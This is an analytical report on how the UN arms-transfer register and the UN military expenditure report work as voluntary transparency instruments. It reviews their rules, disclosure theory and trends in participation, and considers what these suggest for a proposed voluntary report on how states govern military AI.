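# The UN Register of Conventional Arms and UN military expenditure reporting as voluntary transparency, and what their record predicts for reports on military AI

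## What the two UN instruments ask states to report

The United Nations runs two voluntary schemes through which governments report publicly on their armed forces. The UN Register of Conventional Arms (the Register) dates from 1991 and collects yearly figures on exports and imports of major weapons. The UN Report on Military Expenditures (the expenditure report) is about ten years older and collects yearly figures on military spending. A state's submission to one of the instruments for one year is called a return, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes it.

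Both instruments are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps meant to reduce suspicion or miscalculation between states without limiting their forces. Neither caps military budgets or forbids arms sales. UNODA explains on its page about the Register that openness is meant to remove ambiguity and so ease tension, encourage restraint in buying and selling arms, and reveal unusual build-ups early enough for diplomats to respond.

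The Register and the expenditure report are useful to study when designing a military AI governance report, a hypothetical annual return in which states would describe the rules, reviews, testing and oversight they apply to AI in their armed forces. Governments would probably write these reports themselves, voluntarily, and send them to a UN office with no power to check them. The Register and the expenditure report have worked this way for more than three and four decades respectively. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because testing procedures are harder to count than tanks or money.

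### Origins

The expenditure report grew out of efforts to cut military budgets. Governments had tried to agree on such cuts since the days of the League of Nations. The early UN proposals, which continued through the 1970s, were aimed at states with large militaries and were meant to free money for development aid. No cuts followed, according to UNODA's *Military Expenditure*, a page on the instrument's history and use. But an agreement to cut budgets requires countries to define military spending the same way, including whether soldiers' pensions count, and the proposals led to a standard reporting form. In resolution 35/142 B, of December 1980, the General Assembly recommended that all member states use the form, and the instrument started in 1981. Its aim gradually shifted from cutting budgets to building confidence, though the Assembly still receives the yearly returns under an agenda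 item called "Reduction of military budgets".

The Register grew out of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The League of Nations had published statistics on the arms trade from 1925 to 1938, but the idea of controlling that trade made no progress during the cold war, when the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of arms exports by value. *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf, 1993), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a "historic consensus" after the invasion that arms transfers can add up to dangerous accumulations. On 9 December 1991 the General Assembly set up the Register through resolution 46/36 L, which passed by 150 votes to none, with two states abstaining and 14 of the 166 members not voting. States submitted the first returns, on transfers in 1992, in 1993.

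The register's founders knew it would be modest. Ian Anthony, who led SIPRI's work on arms transfers at the time, wrote in the preface to *Arms Watch* that critics who wanted a compulsory, detailed register had misread the options, because governments would accept either a voluntary, limited one or none. The resolution provided for later expansion, but Anthony expected that to take years because governments would first want to see that the early reports had not harmed them.

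### A return to the Register

The yearly cycle starts in February, when UNODA sends a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, to every member state's mission to the UN. In the note of 18 February 2026, UNODA (2026) asked for data on 2025 by 31 May. Officials in each capital then gather the figures, which may come from customs, the security forces or the arms industry. States that record only the export and import licences they grant may report those instead, provided they mark them as licences.

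A weapon belongs in the return if it falls into one of seven categories, which date from 1991 and cover arms regarded as "indispensable to offensive operations". The thresholds below come from the definitions in United Nations (2016), a review of the Register, with one later addition to category V.

| Category | What falls within it |
|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | At least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a direct-fire main gun of 75 mm or more |
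| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Able to carry a squad of four or more infantry, or armed with a weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket systems of 75 mm or more, mainly for indirect fire |
| IV. Combat aircraft and armed drones | Fixed-wing or variable-wing, with or without a crew, built or modified to attack targets |
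| V. Attack helicopters and rotary-wing armed drones | Built or modified to attack targets with guided or unguided weapons |
| VI. Warships | 500 tonnes or more, or smaller if equipped with missiles or torpedoes that reach at least 25 km |
| VII. Missiles and launchers | Range of at least 25 km, leaving out ground-to-air missiles; portable air-defence systems form a separate subcategory |

These definitions leave room for judgement, which probably explains some of the differences between what an exporter and an importer report about the same deal, according to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024). The paper does not treat this room for judgement as a serious defect, since the Register sets no legal standard and an official in doubt can always report more.

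The minimum report gives, for each category, the country at the other end of the transfer and the number of items. Wezeman and colleagues give the example of a state X that imports 10 tanks of one type and 15 of another from state Y. X need only report 25 items in category I from Y, although it may list the 10 and the 15 separately. Either way, readers do not learn the tanks' model or age.

That sort of detail goes in an optional "remarks" column, which has space for a description of the item and comments on the transfer. Malaysia's return for 2021 listed six attack helicopters from the United States, and the description showed that they were a type with known and limited capabilities. The same return listed 48 missiles from Norway but described them only as "surface-to-surface". Readers had to use other public sources to work out that these were probably advanced, long-range anti-ship missiles.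 From the counts alone, readers would have learned almost nothing about Malaysia's new capabilities.

States also decide for themselves when a transfer has happened. The form lists several criteria, including when the equipment leaves the exporter's territory, when it arrives in the importer's, and when legal title passes, and each state ticks the ones it used. So an exporter and an importer can both follow the instructions and still report the same shipment in different years.

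Governments argued for years over whether to add an eighth category for small arms and light weapons, which range from pistols and assault rifles to small mortars. In 2016 they settled on a "seven-plus-one" formula, at first as a trial. Under it, states report small arms alongside the seven categories but on a separate form. UNODA's 2026 note quotes the General Assembly as calling it important that states "in a position to do so" supply these data, a softer request than the one for tanks and aircraft.

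A state that neither exported nor imported anything in the seven categories should still send a nil return, declaring that it has nothing to report for that year. Without one, nobody can tell whether the state made no transfers or has stopped taking part. The 2016 expert group held that nil returns matter as much for confidence as returns that contain data. A state with no plans to trade in these weapons can now file a rolling nil return, which stays valid for three years.

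Finally, states have always been free to add background information about the weapons they hold, the weapons they buy from their own industry, and their relevant policies and laws.

The returns, including late ones, then go into a public online database. A party to the Arms Trade Treaty can tick a box that lets UNODA reuse its treaty report as its return. In 1991, European governments were already exchanging military information through the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, but only with one another, and Anthony wrote in 1993 that outsiders did not know why these governments had agreed to make the Register public.

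### A return to the expenditure report

The request for military expenditure reports also goes out in February, and the deadline is 30 April. States report on the latest fiscal year for which they have figures. In its note on these reports, UNODA (2026) offers four forms (standardized, simplified, single-figure and nil) and lets each state choose the one that suits its accounts. States may add remarks on matters such as spending as a share of GDP, large changes since the last report, or defence policy.

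The standardized form is a grid. Its rows list types of cost under personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development. There are 28 rows, including conscripts, military pensions, ammunition and nuclear warheads. The ten columns include land, naval and air forces, strategic forces, central administration and UN peacekeeping. A state that filled in every box would report 280 figures, not counting totals.

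States can leave parts of the expenditure form blank. Australia's return for fiscal year 2024, printed in the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), totals A$60.99 billion. It lists A$23.18 billion for personnel, including A$9.92 billion for pensions, A$21.81 billion for operations and maintenance, A$15.18 billion for procurement and construction, and A$0.82 billion for research and development. The form has separate procurement lines for categories such as aircraft, missiles, ships and armoured vehicles, but Australia left them all blank and entered the full A$14.07 billion under "Other". The return shows that the army, navy and air force each received about A$4 billion for equipment, with the rest under central administration, but not how much was spent on ships or missiles. Albania, with a far smaller budget,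 gave a little more detail on the same form. It put 2.87 billion of its 3.66 billion leks of procurement under ground-force weapons and other ordnance, and most of the remainder under electronics and communications.

The simplified form keeps the four main types of cost and splits them only between land, naval, air and other forces. Bangladesh used it to report spending of about 150 billion taka. The single-figure form asks only for total spending, which Armenia reported as about 549 billion drams. Andorra, which has no armed forces, filed a nil return.

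Each of these counts as one return, so Armenia's one number counts as much as a full grid in a tally of states taking part. Of the 62 returns in the Secretary-General's 2025 report, 23 used the standardized form, 23 the simplified form and 7 the single figure, 8 were nil returns, and one came in another format. A return may also contain only information that is already public. SIPRI has produced a guide, with worked examples for most UN members, to preparing returns from budget documents that governments have already published.

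### Duty, checking, penalties and discussion

The General Assembly "calls upon" states to report to both instruments, but states have no legal duty to do so. The literature calls these instruments "stand-alone", meaning that they do not belong to a treaty or a wider political process that might give governments another reason to keep reporting.

The UN also does not verify the returns it receives. The 2025 table of expenditure returns lists Kuwait among the states that filed a nil return, although Kuwait has an army, a navy and an air force. Because every arms transfer involves an exporter and an importer, anyone can compare their Register returns when both states report. Laurance and colleagues described this cross-checking, which this report calls mirror comparison, as a unique feature of the Register, but no UN body carries it out. Military spending has no second party to file a matching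 figure, and neither would most of what a military AI governance report might contain.

States face no penalty for not reporting or for leaving things out. The 2016 expert group noted that security concerns sometimes lead states to submit incomplete returns, and it accepted this "in the light of the voluntary nature of reporting". It considered an incomplete return better for confidence than none. That seems right, but accepting incomplete returns also lets a state choose what to omit and still be listed as a participant.

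Finally, there is no standing forum where governments discuss the returns, which may be the most consequential gap given what the founders had in mind. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, then SIPRI's director, argued in the foreword to *Arms Watch* that agreed official data are a precondition for talks on security, because without them a government that wants to stall can dispute the numbers. UNODA similarly calls publication of the expenditure report only a first step, after which officials from different countries "may meet" to discuss their spending, and it offers to help regional organisations arrange such meetings. Transparency in armaments is also on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva, but that debate covers the subject at large, and no body has the regular task of asking governments to explain their purchases.

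### Why importers disclose more

Resolution 46/36 L called for a register that would be "universal and non-discriminatory". The Register is universal in the sense that every UN member may take part, but it is harder to defend as non-discriminatory. If two neighbours each add 50 tanks to their armies in the same year, one by buying them abroad and the other by building them at home, the General Assembly requests the first to report its tanks but only invites the second to do so, as background information. The effect on the military balance is the same, so if the aim is to spot destabilizing accumulations, both sets of tanks should be reported.

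The burden of disclosure falls on states without an arms industry, mostly smaller and poorer ones, while the largest military powers buy much of their equipment from domestic manufacturers. These powers report their exports, but those reports give information about their customers' arsenals rather than their own. The 2016 expert group acknowledged the problem. It considered a proposal to request data on domestic procurement on the same basis as imports, but recommended that the Secretary-General continue to "invite" states to provide the data.

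It is less clear whether the imbalance discourages states from reporting. In 2023, SIPRI raised it with officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, which all depend largely on imports. Wezeman and colleagues report that the officials recognised the imbalance but did not think it harmed the Register's wider goal, and that it played no part in their decisions on whether to report. Three states are a small sample, and each had filed at least 14 returns, so they were unlikely to be the states that objected most.

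### Expert groups and the scope of the Register

About every three years the Secretary-General convenes a group of governmental experts to review how the Register works and recommend changes, which then go to the General Assembly. The members are mainly diplomats and defence officials who represent their governments. The first group met in 1994. The tenth, in 2022, had members from 20 states, including China, India, Russia and the United States, and adopted its report by consensus (UNODA, 2022). A government that dislikes a proposed change therefore has a good chance of stopping it.

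The Register still uses the seven categories set in 1991, with small changes. In 2003 the expert group recommended lowering the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 mm and adding portable air-defence systems. In 2006 the next group lowered the warship threshold from 750 to 500 tonnes. Armed fixed-wing drones got their own subcategory in 2016 and armed rotary-wing drones in 2022, when the group also recommended optional forms for reporting holdings and domestic procurement. The General Assembly endorsed these additions.

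More proposals were not adopted than were. In 2016 alone the group considered adding ground-to-air missiles and aircraft for refuelling, reconnaissance and command, and lowering the thresholds for artillery and warships again. It passed all of these proposals on to the next group. It also discussed what automated versions of conventional arms might mean for the Register, but armed drones are the only ones its recommendations cover.

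Part of the resistance to widening the Register arises because the UN Security Council has occasionally used its categories to define an arms embargo. A government that agrees to widen the Register may therefore be widening a future embargo too. One delegation gave this as a reason to be sceptical of any expansion in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in late 2025, according to a UN transcript. The Assembly nonetheless decided that December to adapt the Register's scope in line with the latest expert group's recommendations. Two months later, UNODA's request to states still covered the seven main categories, with small arms alongside.

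## What theory says about voluntary disclosure between states

The usual argument for the Register and the expenditure report starts from the security dilemma, the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. But a navy of that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to. A government that cannot read its rival's intentions, and is unsure even how many ships the rival has, will tend to plan for the worst and build more of its own.

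Jervis used Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to show how states that all want peace can still end up in an arms race. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit. Two states may likewise prefer mutual restraint but arm because each doubts the other. Accurate information should help them, because a government that feared its neighbour had bought 200 tanks can leave its own budget alone if it learns the number was 20.

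The UN adopted this reasoning. A 1992 UN study, quoted in Gill and Mak's *Arms, Transparency and Security in South-East Asia* (1997), argued that transparency could keep states from overestimating foreign threats and dampen arms races fuelled by misperception. The standard example is the cold war, when the United States vastly overestimated the Soviet Union's bombers and missiles, which worsened the nuclear arms race. Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006), a study of how international institutions use information to prevent war, cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that reconnaissance satellites helped prevent such panics from recurring. Voluntary returns are a weaker safeguard than satellites, though, because the United States took the satellite pictures itself and did not have to rely on Moscow's word.

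Jervis, who was writing about inspection rather than reporting, thought inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful, but it can give warning. He also thought it helped to break one large bargain into many small ones, because each side then risks little at any one step. Annual reporting is somewhat similar, since a government that reports when its rivals do not has disclosed only one year's figures and can stop reporting.

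### When accurate information does not calm anyone

All of this assumes the fear is mistaken. If the neighbour has in fact bought 200 tanks, an honest return confirms the fear. Lindley therefore pairs most of his hopeful hypotheses with their opposites. Transparency may calm unwarranted fears or confirm justified ones, and it may prevent a war or help an attacker plan one.

The effect of disclosure depends partly on which state learns what. Accurate figures can reassure a state that is content with its borders and has overestimated its neighbour, but correcting the same mistake in an expansionist state is more dangerous because the mistake was deterring it. According to Lindley, weak states have particular reason to worry because they depend more on bluff. He also cites the political scientist Barry Posen's warning that intrusive inspections could show an attacker the terrain and hidden defences.

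Lindley tested his hypotheses on the Concert of Europe, the great powers' forum for managing crises after 1814, and on four UN peacekeeping missions. In January 1815, during a crisis over Poland and Saxony, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty against Russia and Prussia, and Britain's foreign secretary revealed it to the Tsar the next day. Russia then made Prussia back down. The disclosure helped keep the peace by intimidating Russia, whereas the UN wanted disclosure to reassure states.

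The peacekeeping cases had mixed results. In Cyprus the two sides were so suspicious that UN reports on military building work along the buffer zone often failed to calm them. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria already knew so much about each other that UN inspections added little. Cambodia was a clear success. Before the UN-run election there, some voters believed that the pencils for marking ballots contained radio beacons that would reveal their choices. UN broadcasts and other voter education countered such rumours, and 90 per cent of voters turned out.

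Lindley concluded that transparency was moderately helpful on the whole and rarely harmful. It worked best in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where people are misinformed but still open to correction and have few other sources of information. His cases involved diplomats meeting face to face or peacekeepers on the ground, so they probably overstate how much annual reports can help. If his finding applies to such reports at all, they should matter least between rivals with good intelligence services and most between states that know little about each other.

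Figures on weapons also don't show what a government intends to do with them. Jervis warned that a government alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a merely insecure state, as Britain did with Hitler. Lindsay (2011), in *Defense Transparency*, therefore defines transparency as a continuing process in which other states can compare what a government discloses about its forces with its declared interests and obligations. He describes a standoff in which the United States says it cannot trust China without more transparency, and China replies that it cannot be transparent without more trust. If China is right that trust must come first, voluntary reports will come mostly from states whose neighbours already did not fear them.

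### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the most exact account of why a state with peaceful plans might still refuse to open up. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The two can make a deal in which the first does not arm and the second offers it better terms on whatever they are disputing. Both then save the cost of an arms race or a war. For the deal to hold, monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

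δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total surplus the deal creates for the two states, G is how much better off a cheat is if its arming succeeds than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight states put on the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Opening up to monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

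If openness only showed whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The inspecting state may then gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping its promise. More openness protects the inspecting state from cheating but makes the inspected state easier to attack, and sometimes no level of openness is acceptable to both.

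Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its government believed the United States would use them to help organise its overthrow. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. The danger also varies with the country. A secretive state whose army runs the factories may give away a great deal more than one with a free press and civilian-run factories, which reveals little that outsiders do not already know.

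Voluntary reports count as a form of openness in this model, and Coe and Vaynman note that they may allow "unintended inferences about undisclosed information". An order for missiles may suggest which ships or aircraft the buyer means to arm. Since the UN instruments set no limits, no state has to reveal enough to prove compliance, and it can leave things out of its return until the rest seems harmless. The trade-off should therefore produce some refusals and a good deal of selective reporting, with returns that omit items, recipients or detail that the form asks for.

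Gill and Mak think the secrecy objection is overstated, since a vast amount of information on arms is already available in open publications and intelligence files. This is a fair reply, but it also implies that the safest returns to submit are those from which rivals learn least.

### Why silence might look bad

Economists have shown that in some conditions people disclose private information voluntarily, even though fear of exposure would seem to keep a state silent when it has no duty to report. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers. They found that every seller ends up disclosing, a result known as "unraveling".

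Suppose each state has a score from 0 to 100 for how reassuring its true military position would look to others, and all scores are equally common. Each state knows its own score and wants others to rate it as highly as possible. It cannot lie, and reporting is free. If no state reports, observers rate them all at the average, 50, so every state above 50 would gain by reporting. Once those states have reported, observers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and rate them at 25. Now every state above 25 gains by reporting, which lowers the average of the silent states to 12.5, and the process repeats. In the end, only a state at exactly 0 has nothing to gain by reporting, so observers take silence as a sign of the lowest score.

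This result is attractive to designers of voluntary schemes because it needs no treaty or penalties, but it does need several things that the UN instruments may lack, most obviously proof. If a state at 10 can submit a return that makes it look like a 90, observers will discount every return. Lindsay likewise says that a credible signal must be costly to fake. Mirror comparison provides some proof for arms transfers if both parties report. In his foreword to the study by Laurance and colleagues, Rotfeld thought that governments were unlikely to falsify their data but would present them in a way that suited their policies. If so, omissions are a bigger problem for observers than false data.

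The states must also want the same kind of reputation. A government may want to look harmless to one neighbour and formidable to another, and no single return can do both. Finally, somebody has to notice which states did not file a return and think less of them for it.

### What happens when reporting has a cost

Suppose now that reporting costs a state c points on the same scale. The cost might be staff time, or it might be the military risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. There will be some score, t, at which a state is indifferent. If it reports, it gets its true score less the cost, t − c. If it stays silent, observers rate it at the average of the states below t, which is t/2. Setting the two equal gives:

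t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If reporting lowers a state's payoff by 10, states below 20 stay silent and 80 per cent report. If it lowers the payoff by 30, states below 60 stay silent and 40 per cent report. At 50 or more, no state gains by reporting. Silent states need not have anything very bad to hide. When reporting lowers the payoff by 30, a state at 55, which is better than average, would be left with 25 if it reported, but observers would rate it at 30 if it stayed silent.

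The example unrealistically gives every state the same disclosure cost. A state with a hostile neighbour may face a cost of 40, and a state among friends a cost of 2. Observers then cannot tell whether a silent state has a low score or a high cost, so they have less reason to hold its silence against it. This makes it easier for all other states to stay silent too.

### Silence as a sign of incapacity

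Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed that unraveling can also stop when disclosure is free, if observers cannot be sure that a silent party has anything to disclose. Similarly, a government ministry may lack the records or staff to complete the form, and outsiders cannot distinguish its silence from that of a ministry with something to hide.

Take 200 states, half of which cannot report whatever their score. The 100 that cannot report have an average score of 50. Of the 100 that can, those below some score t stay silent, which makes t states with an average of t/2. A state at the threshold is indifferent when its own score equals the average of everyone who is silent:

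t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

The solution is about 41, so 41 of the states that could report stay silent, because others cannot tell them apart from the 100 that could not. Only the other 59, about 29 per cent of all states, report, even though reporting is free and no state lies.

If only a tenth of states were unable to report, the threshold would fall to 24 and about 68 per cent of all states would report. Among states that were already able to report, the share reporting would rise from 59 to 76 per cent, because incapacity would be a less plausible excuse. Training officials in one country may therefore put pressure on governments elsewhere that never needed the training. Nil returns can help in a similar way, since each one takes a state out of the silent group and makes the silence of the rest more telling.

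These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to data. Nobody has measured how reassuring each state's military position would look, or the burden of filing a return on the same scale, so the 80, 40 and 29 per cent are not forecasts for the Register or the expenditure report.

### Reporting and good conduct

Even if states that report turned out to buy fewer weapons and have fewer disputes than states that do not, reporting might not be the cause. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), a paper about treaties. Other scholars had taken high rates of compliance as a sign that states keep their promises without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states may comply because they sign treaties that ask little more of them than they would have done anyway. They thought the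 important measure was the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement moves states from what they would have done without it.

This selection problem is probably worse for voluntary reporting. A government that already publishes a detailed defence budget and debates arms sales in parliament loses almost nothing by completing a return. Such governments may well be on better terms with their neighbours too. Reporting would then correlate with good conduct even if no foreign official had ever read a return.

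Following the same state before and after it starts or stops reporting is more informative than comparing reporters with non-reporters. It is still not conclusive, since a state may begin to report because its relations have already improved. A better test would use a change that made reporting easier for some states for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as a new form or a training programme.

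### What the record should show

These arguments do not form an accepted theory of arms registers. Edward Laurance noted in a chapter of the volume by Gill and Mak that the first two UN expert groups to review the Register had agreed that no such theory existed. He thought that to prevent conflict a register needed, besides data, an account of how arms build-ups lead to war, early-warning indicators, a forum for consultation, and policies for dealing with the build-ups that cause concern. Still, the arguments lead to sufficiently different predictions that the record can help in choosing between them.

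If failing to report counts against a state, the participation rate (the share of UN members that submit a return for a given year) should rise as the remaining holdouts become more conspicuous. Officials should also remember foreign governments asking about missing returns. A long plateau or a fall in participation would suggest that few people notice who reports, or that silent states can plausibly blame the burden of reporting or a lack of capacity.

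Security concerns and lack of capacity should produce different reporting patterns. A state that fears exposure should omit sensitive items or stop reporting when relations with a neighbour worsen, and its returns should be fullest on deals that are already public. A state short of staff should report erratically, and more reliably when it gets simpler forms and reminders. States that trade no major weapons and have no serious rivals are the most useful cases for telling the two explanations apart, because they have almost nothing to conceal. If many of them fail to submit even a nil return, secrecy cannot be the main explanation.

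Reassurance is harder to observe, but Lindley proposes a workable test. After a disclosure, other states should lower their threat assessments because of the new facts. For the UN instruments, evidence of this would be defence planners naming a report that changed their estimate of a neighbour, most likely in regions where other sources are poor. If the selection problem explains most of the pattern, states that begin to report will already have been publishing similar information, and their arms purchases will change little.

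The predictions diverge most when a war or an arms race begins. Accurate information about a rival is most valuable then, so states have to keep reporting through the crisis if the instruments are to calm fears. The trade-off between transparency and security implies that many will stop reporting.

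## How many states report, and which ones

Participation in the Register rose at first, as would be expected if failing to report counted against a state. Returns for 2001 came from 124 states, about two-thirds of the UN's members at the time, according to Wezeman's *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (2019). More than 100 states reported for each year from 2002 to 2006. Participation then dropped, and only 45 states, fewer than a quarter of the membership, reported for 2016.

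The number of returns fell until about 2016 and has since partly recovered, so the common summary that participation is declining is out of date. The table counts returns by the year the arms transfers took place.

| Transfers in | Returns | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | 66% |
| 2013 | 62 | 32% |
| 2014 | 56 | 29% |
| 2015 | 55 | 28% |
| 2016 | 45 | 23% |
| 2017 | 48 | 25% |
| 2021 | 65 | 34% |
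| 2022 | 79 | 41% |
| 2023 | 72 | 37% |
| 2024 | 76 | 39% |
| 2025 (so far) | 72 | 37% |

The figures up to 2017 come from Wezeman (March 2019). The later ones come from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), a presentation by a policy officer at the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat. These later figures combine the reports in the Register's online database on 23 August 2026 with others that UNODA had posted on its website.

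The annual number of returns to the Register fell by 79 between 2001 and 2016, and by 2024 it had regained 31, or about two-fifths of the loss. The General Assembly noted in resolution 80/28, of December 2025, that more states had reported for 2020–24 than for 2016–19. Most of the recovery had happened by 2022, and the total has since fluctuated without a clear trend. Nijs's counts for 2021 and 2022 include more late returns because they were made years afterwards, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. The recovery is still real, since the 72 returns for 2025 had arrived within eight months of the end of that year, whereas Wezeman could find only 48 for 2017 after more than fourteen months.

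Averages by decade hide these turning points. Wezeman and colleagues put the average participation rate at 54 per cent for 1992–2001, 49 per cent for 2002–11 and 28 per cent for 2012–21. The 2002–11 average combines five years with more than 100 returns each and the slump that followed, while the 2012–21 period ends just as the recovery begins.

Most states that do not report to the Register now have reported in the past. UNODA counts 175 members that have reported at least once, which leaves 18 that never have. The 2016 expert group looked at 163 states that had voted for the Register in the General Assembly in 2011 or 2013, and found that 69 of them had not reported in 2011–15. Of those 69, 39 had last reported between 2005 and 2010, 22 had last reported before 2005, and eight had never reported. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 did not report in those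 five years, though all but one of them had reported before (United Nations figures). A government that sponsors a call for everyone to report and then does not report itself presumably expects little embarrassment, which counts against the idea that states are penalized for not reporting.

### Late returns and false trends

Many states report to the Register after the 31 May deadline. Only 21 of the 69 states that reported in 2013 met it, and only 16 of 59 did in 2014. A count of reporting states therefore depends heavily on its date.

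The UN's annual report on arms transfers in 2017 included 36 states. Four more had filed through a disused UN database, and the UN had probably overlooked their reports. Another eight filed by the middle of March 2019, which brought the total to 48, a third more than the UN had published. Wezeman's list of those eight includes India, then the world's largest arms importer, and China, France and the Netherlands, which were among the ten largest exporters.

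The total for a given year keeps growing after that, and different UN publications can give different figures for it. UNODA's disarmament yearbook gave a total of 65 returns filed in 2024. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) gave 71 for 2024 and 75 for 2025. Comparing the yearbook's 65 with the note's 75 would suggest a rise of ten returns, but the note's own figures show a rise of four.

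The expenditure report has the same problem. In 2025 the Secretary-General published a table with 64 returns for 2023, 57 for 2024 and 62 for 2025. The totals for 2023 and 2024 included returns that arrived after the Secretary-General's report for the year was published, and the total for 2025 could not yet include any. The table therefore doesn't show whether participation in 2025 had returned to its 2023 level. The next table separates the counts at publication from the counts that include late returns, using the United Nations reports for 2024 and 2025 and UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

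| Year filed | Returns at publication | Latest total, with late returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 45 |
| 2023 | 59 | 64 |
| 2024 | 54 | 58 |
| 2025 | 62 | 66 |

In both columns, 2025 had the most returns of the four years. The latest total of 66 is 34 per cent of UN members, slightly below the Register's rate. The increase from 2022 to 2023 was 27 returns at publication, but 19 once late returns were included. Four years are too few to show a long-term trend, but they do not show a decline.

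Comparisons between years may become harder, because the online databases now update automatically as states file, so the total can change from day to day. Anyone making these comparisons will need to record the date of each count.

### Nil returns

Nil returns, which report no transfers, count towards participation in the Register, and they account for about three-quarters of the fall in participation between 2007 and 2012. In 2007, 113 states filed returns, and 53 per cent of the returns were nil. In 2012, 52 states filed, and 25 per cent of the returns were nil. Nil returns therefore fell from about 60 to 13, while returns with at least one transfer fell from about 53 to 39.

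The Register lost less data than the fall in the number of reporting states suggests, and the loss was mostly in imports. On average, 31 states a year reported exports in 2012–15, about the same as in 2008–11, while the number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. The high counts of the early 2000s probably made the Register look more informative than it was, because so many of the forms were empty.

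The loss of nil returns suggests that secrecy isn't the only reason reporting fell, because a state with no transfers has none to hide. Some of the 47 may have begun trading arms without reporting it, but probably few did.

The expert group's remedy, the rolling nil return, also complicates the counts, because one form can put a state in the total for three years. Luxembourg filed one for 2016 that also covered 2017, so Wezeman counted it among the 48 states for 2017. Part of the recovery may therefore reflect old forms that are still valid rather than new decisions to report.

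The number of military expenditure reports at publication rose by eight between 2024 and 2025, but almost none of the increase came from governments that said how they spent the money. Nil returns rose from four to eight and single-figure returns from three to seven, while returns on the standardized and simplified forms, which break spending down, fell from 47 to 46. One other state used its own format in 2025.

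### Regions

European states are the main participants in both instruments. The next table groups states by SIPRI's regions, which for this purpose put Türkiye in the Middle East. The Register figures are Wezeman's, and the last column groups the 62 states in the Secretary-General's 2025 report by the same regions.

| Region (UN members) | Register, for 2013 | Register, for 2017 | Expenditure report, filed 2025 |
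|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (54) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Americas (35) | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Asia (28) | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Europe (47) | 41 | 36 | 36 |
| Middle East (15) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Oceania (14) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the states that reported to the Register for 2017 were European. Outside Europe, only 12 of 146 UN members (8 per cent) reported. In 2025, 26 of the 146 submitted military expenditure reports, and the higher number was largely due to Latin America. Liberia was the only African state to submit one, and it was a nil return.

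Participation was once much wider. In both 2001 and 2003, 17 African states filed with the Register, but in 2015 none did. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number fell from 26 of 33 states in 2002 to 16 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. South-East Asia had one of the best records in the world, with 9 of its 11 states reporting for 2002. For each year from 2017 to 2020, Singapore was the only state in the region to report.

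Wezeman notes that participation has been especially low in Africa and the Middle East, where conflicts and tensions between states are common, as one would expect from the trade-off between transparency and security. But danger cannot be the whole explanation, because participation for 2017 was as low in Oceania, where few states have a serious military rival, as in either of those regions. European governments had already committed to exchanging the same data within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), so filing with the Register takes them little extra work and tells their neighbours little they would not learn anyway.

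This distribution is poorly suited to a confidence-building measure, because the returns come mainly from a region with many other sources of information, where Lindley's findings suggest they matter least. The totals for 2021–25 do not show whether the recovery has spread beyond that region.

### How much of the arms trade the Register captures

The number of states that report is a poor guide to how much of the world's arms trade or military spending their reports cover. UNODA estimates that the Register covers around 90 per cent of the arms trade by volume, and the 2016 expert group used the same figure when just over a quarter of UN members were reporting.

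Both numbers can be right because a few countries account for most arms exports. The ten largest exporters accounted for 89 per cent of the volume of arms exports in 2013–17. All of them except Israel reported for 2017, and those nine accounted for 86 per cent. The smaller exporters that reported added a little more. Wezeman concluded that the UN's estimate was plausible even for a year when only 48 states took part.

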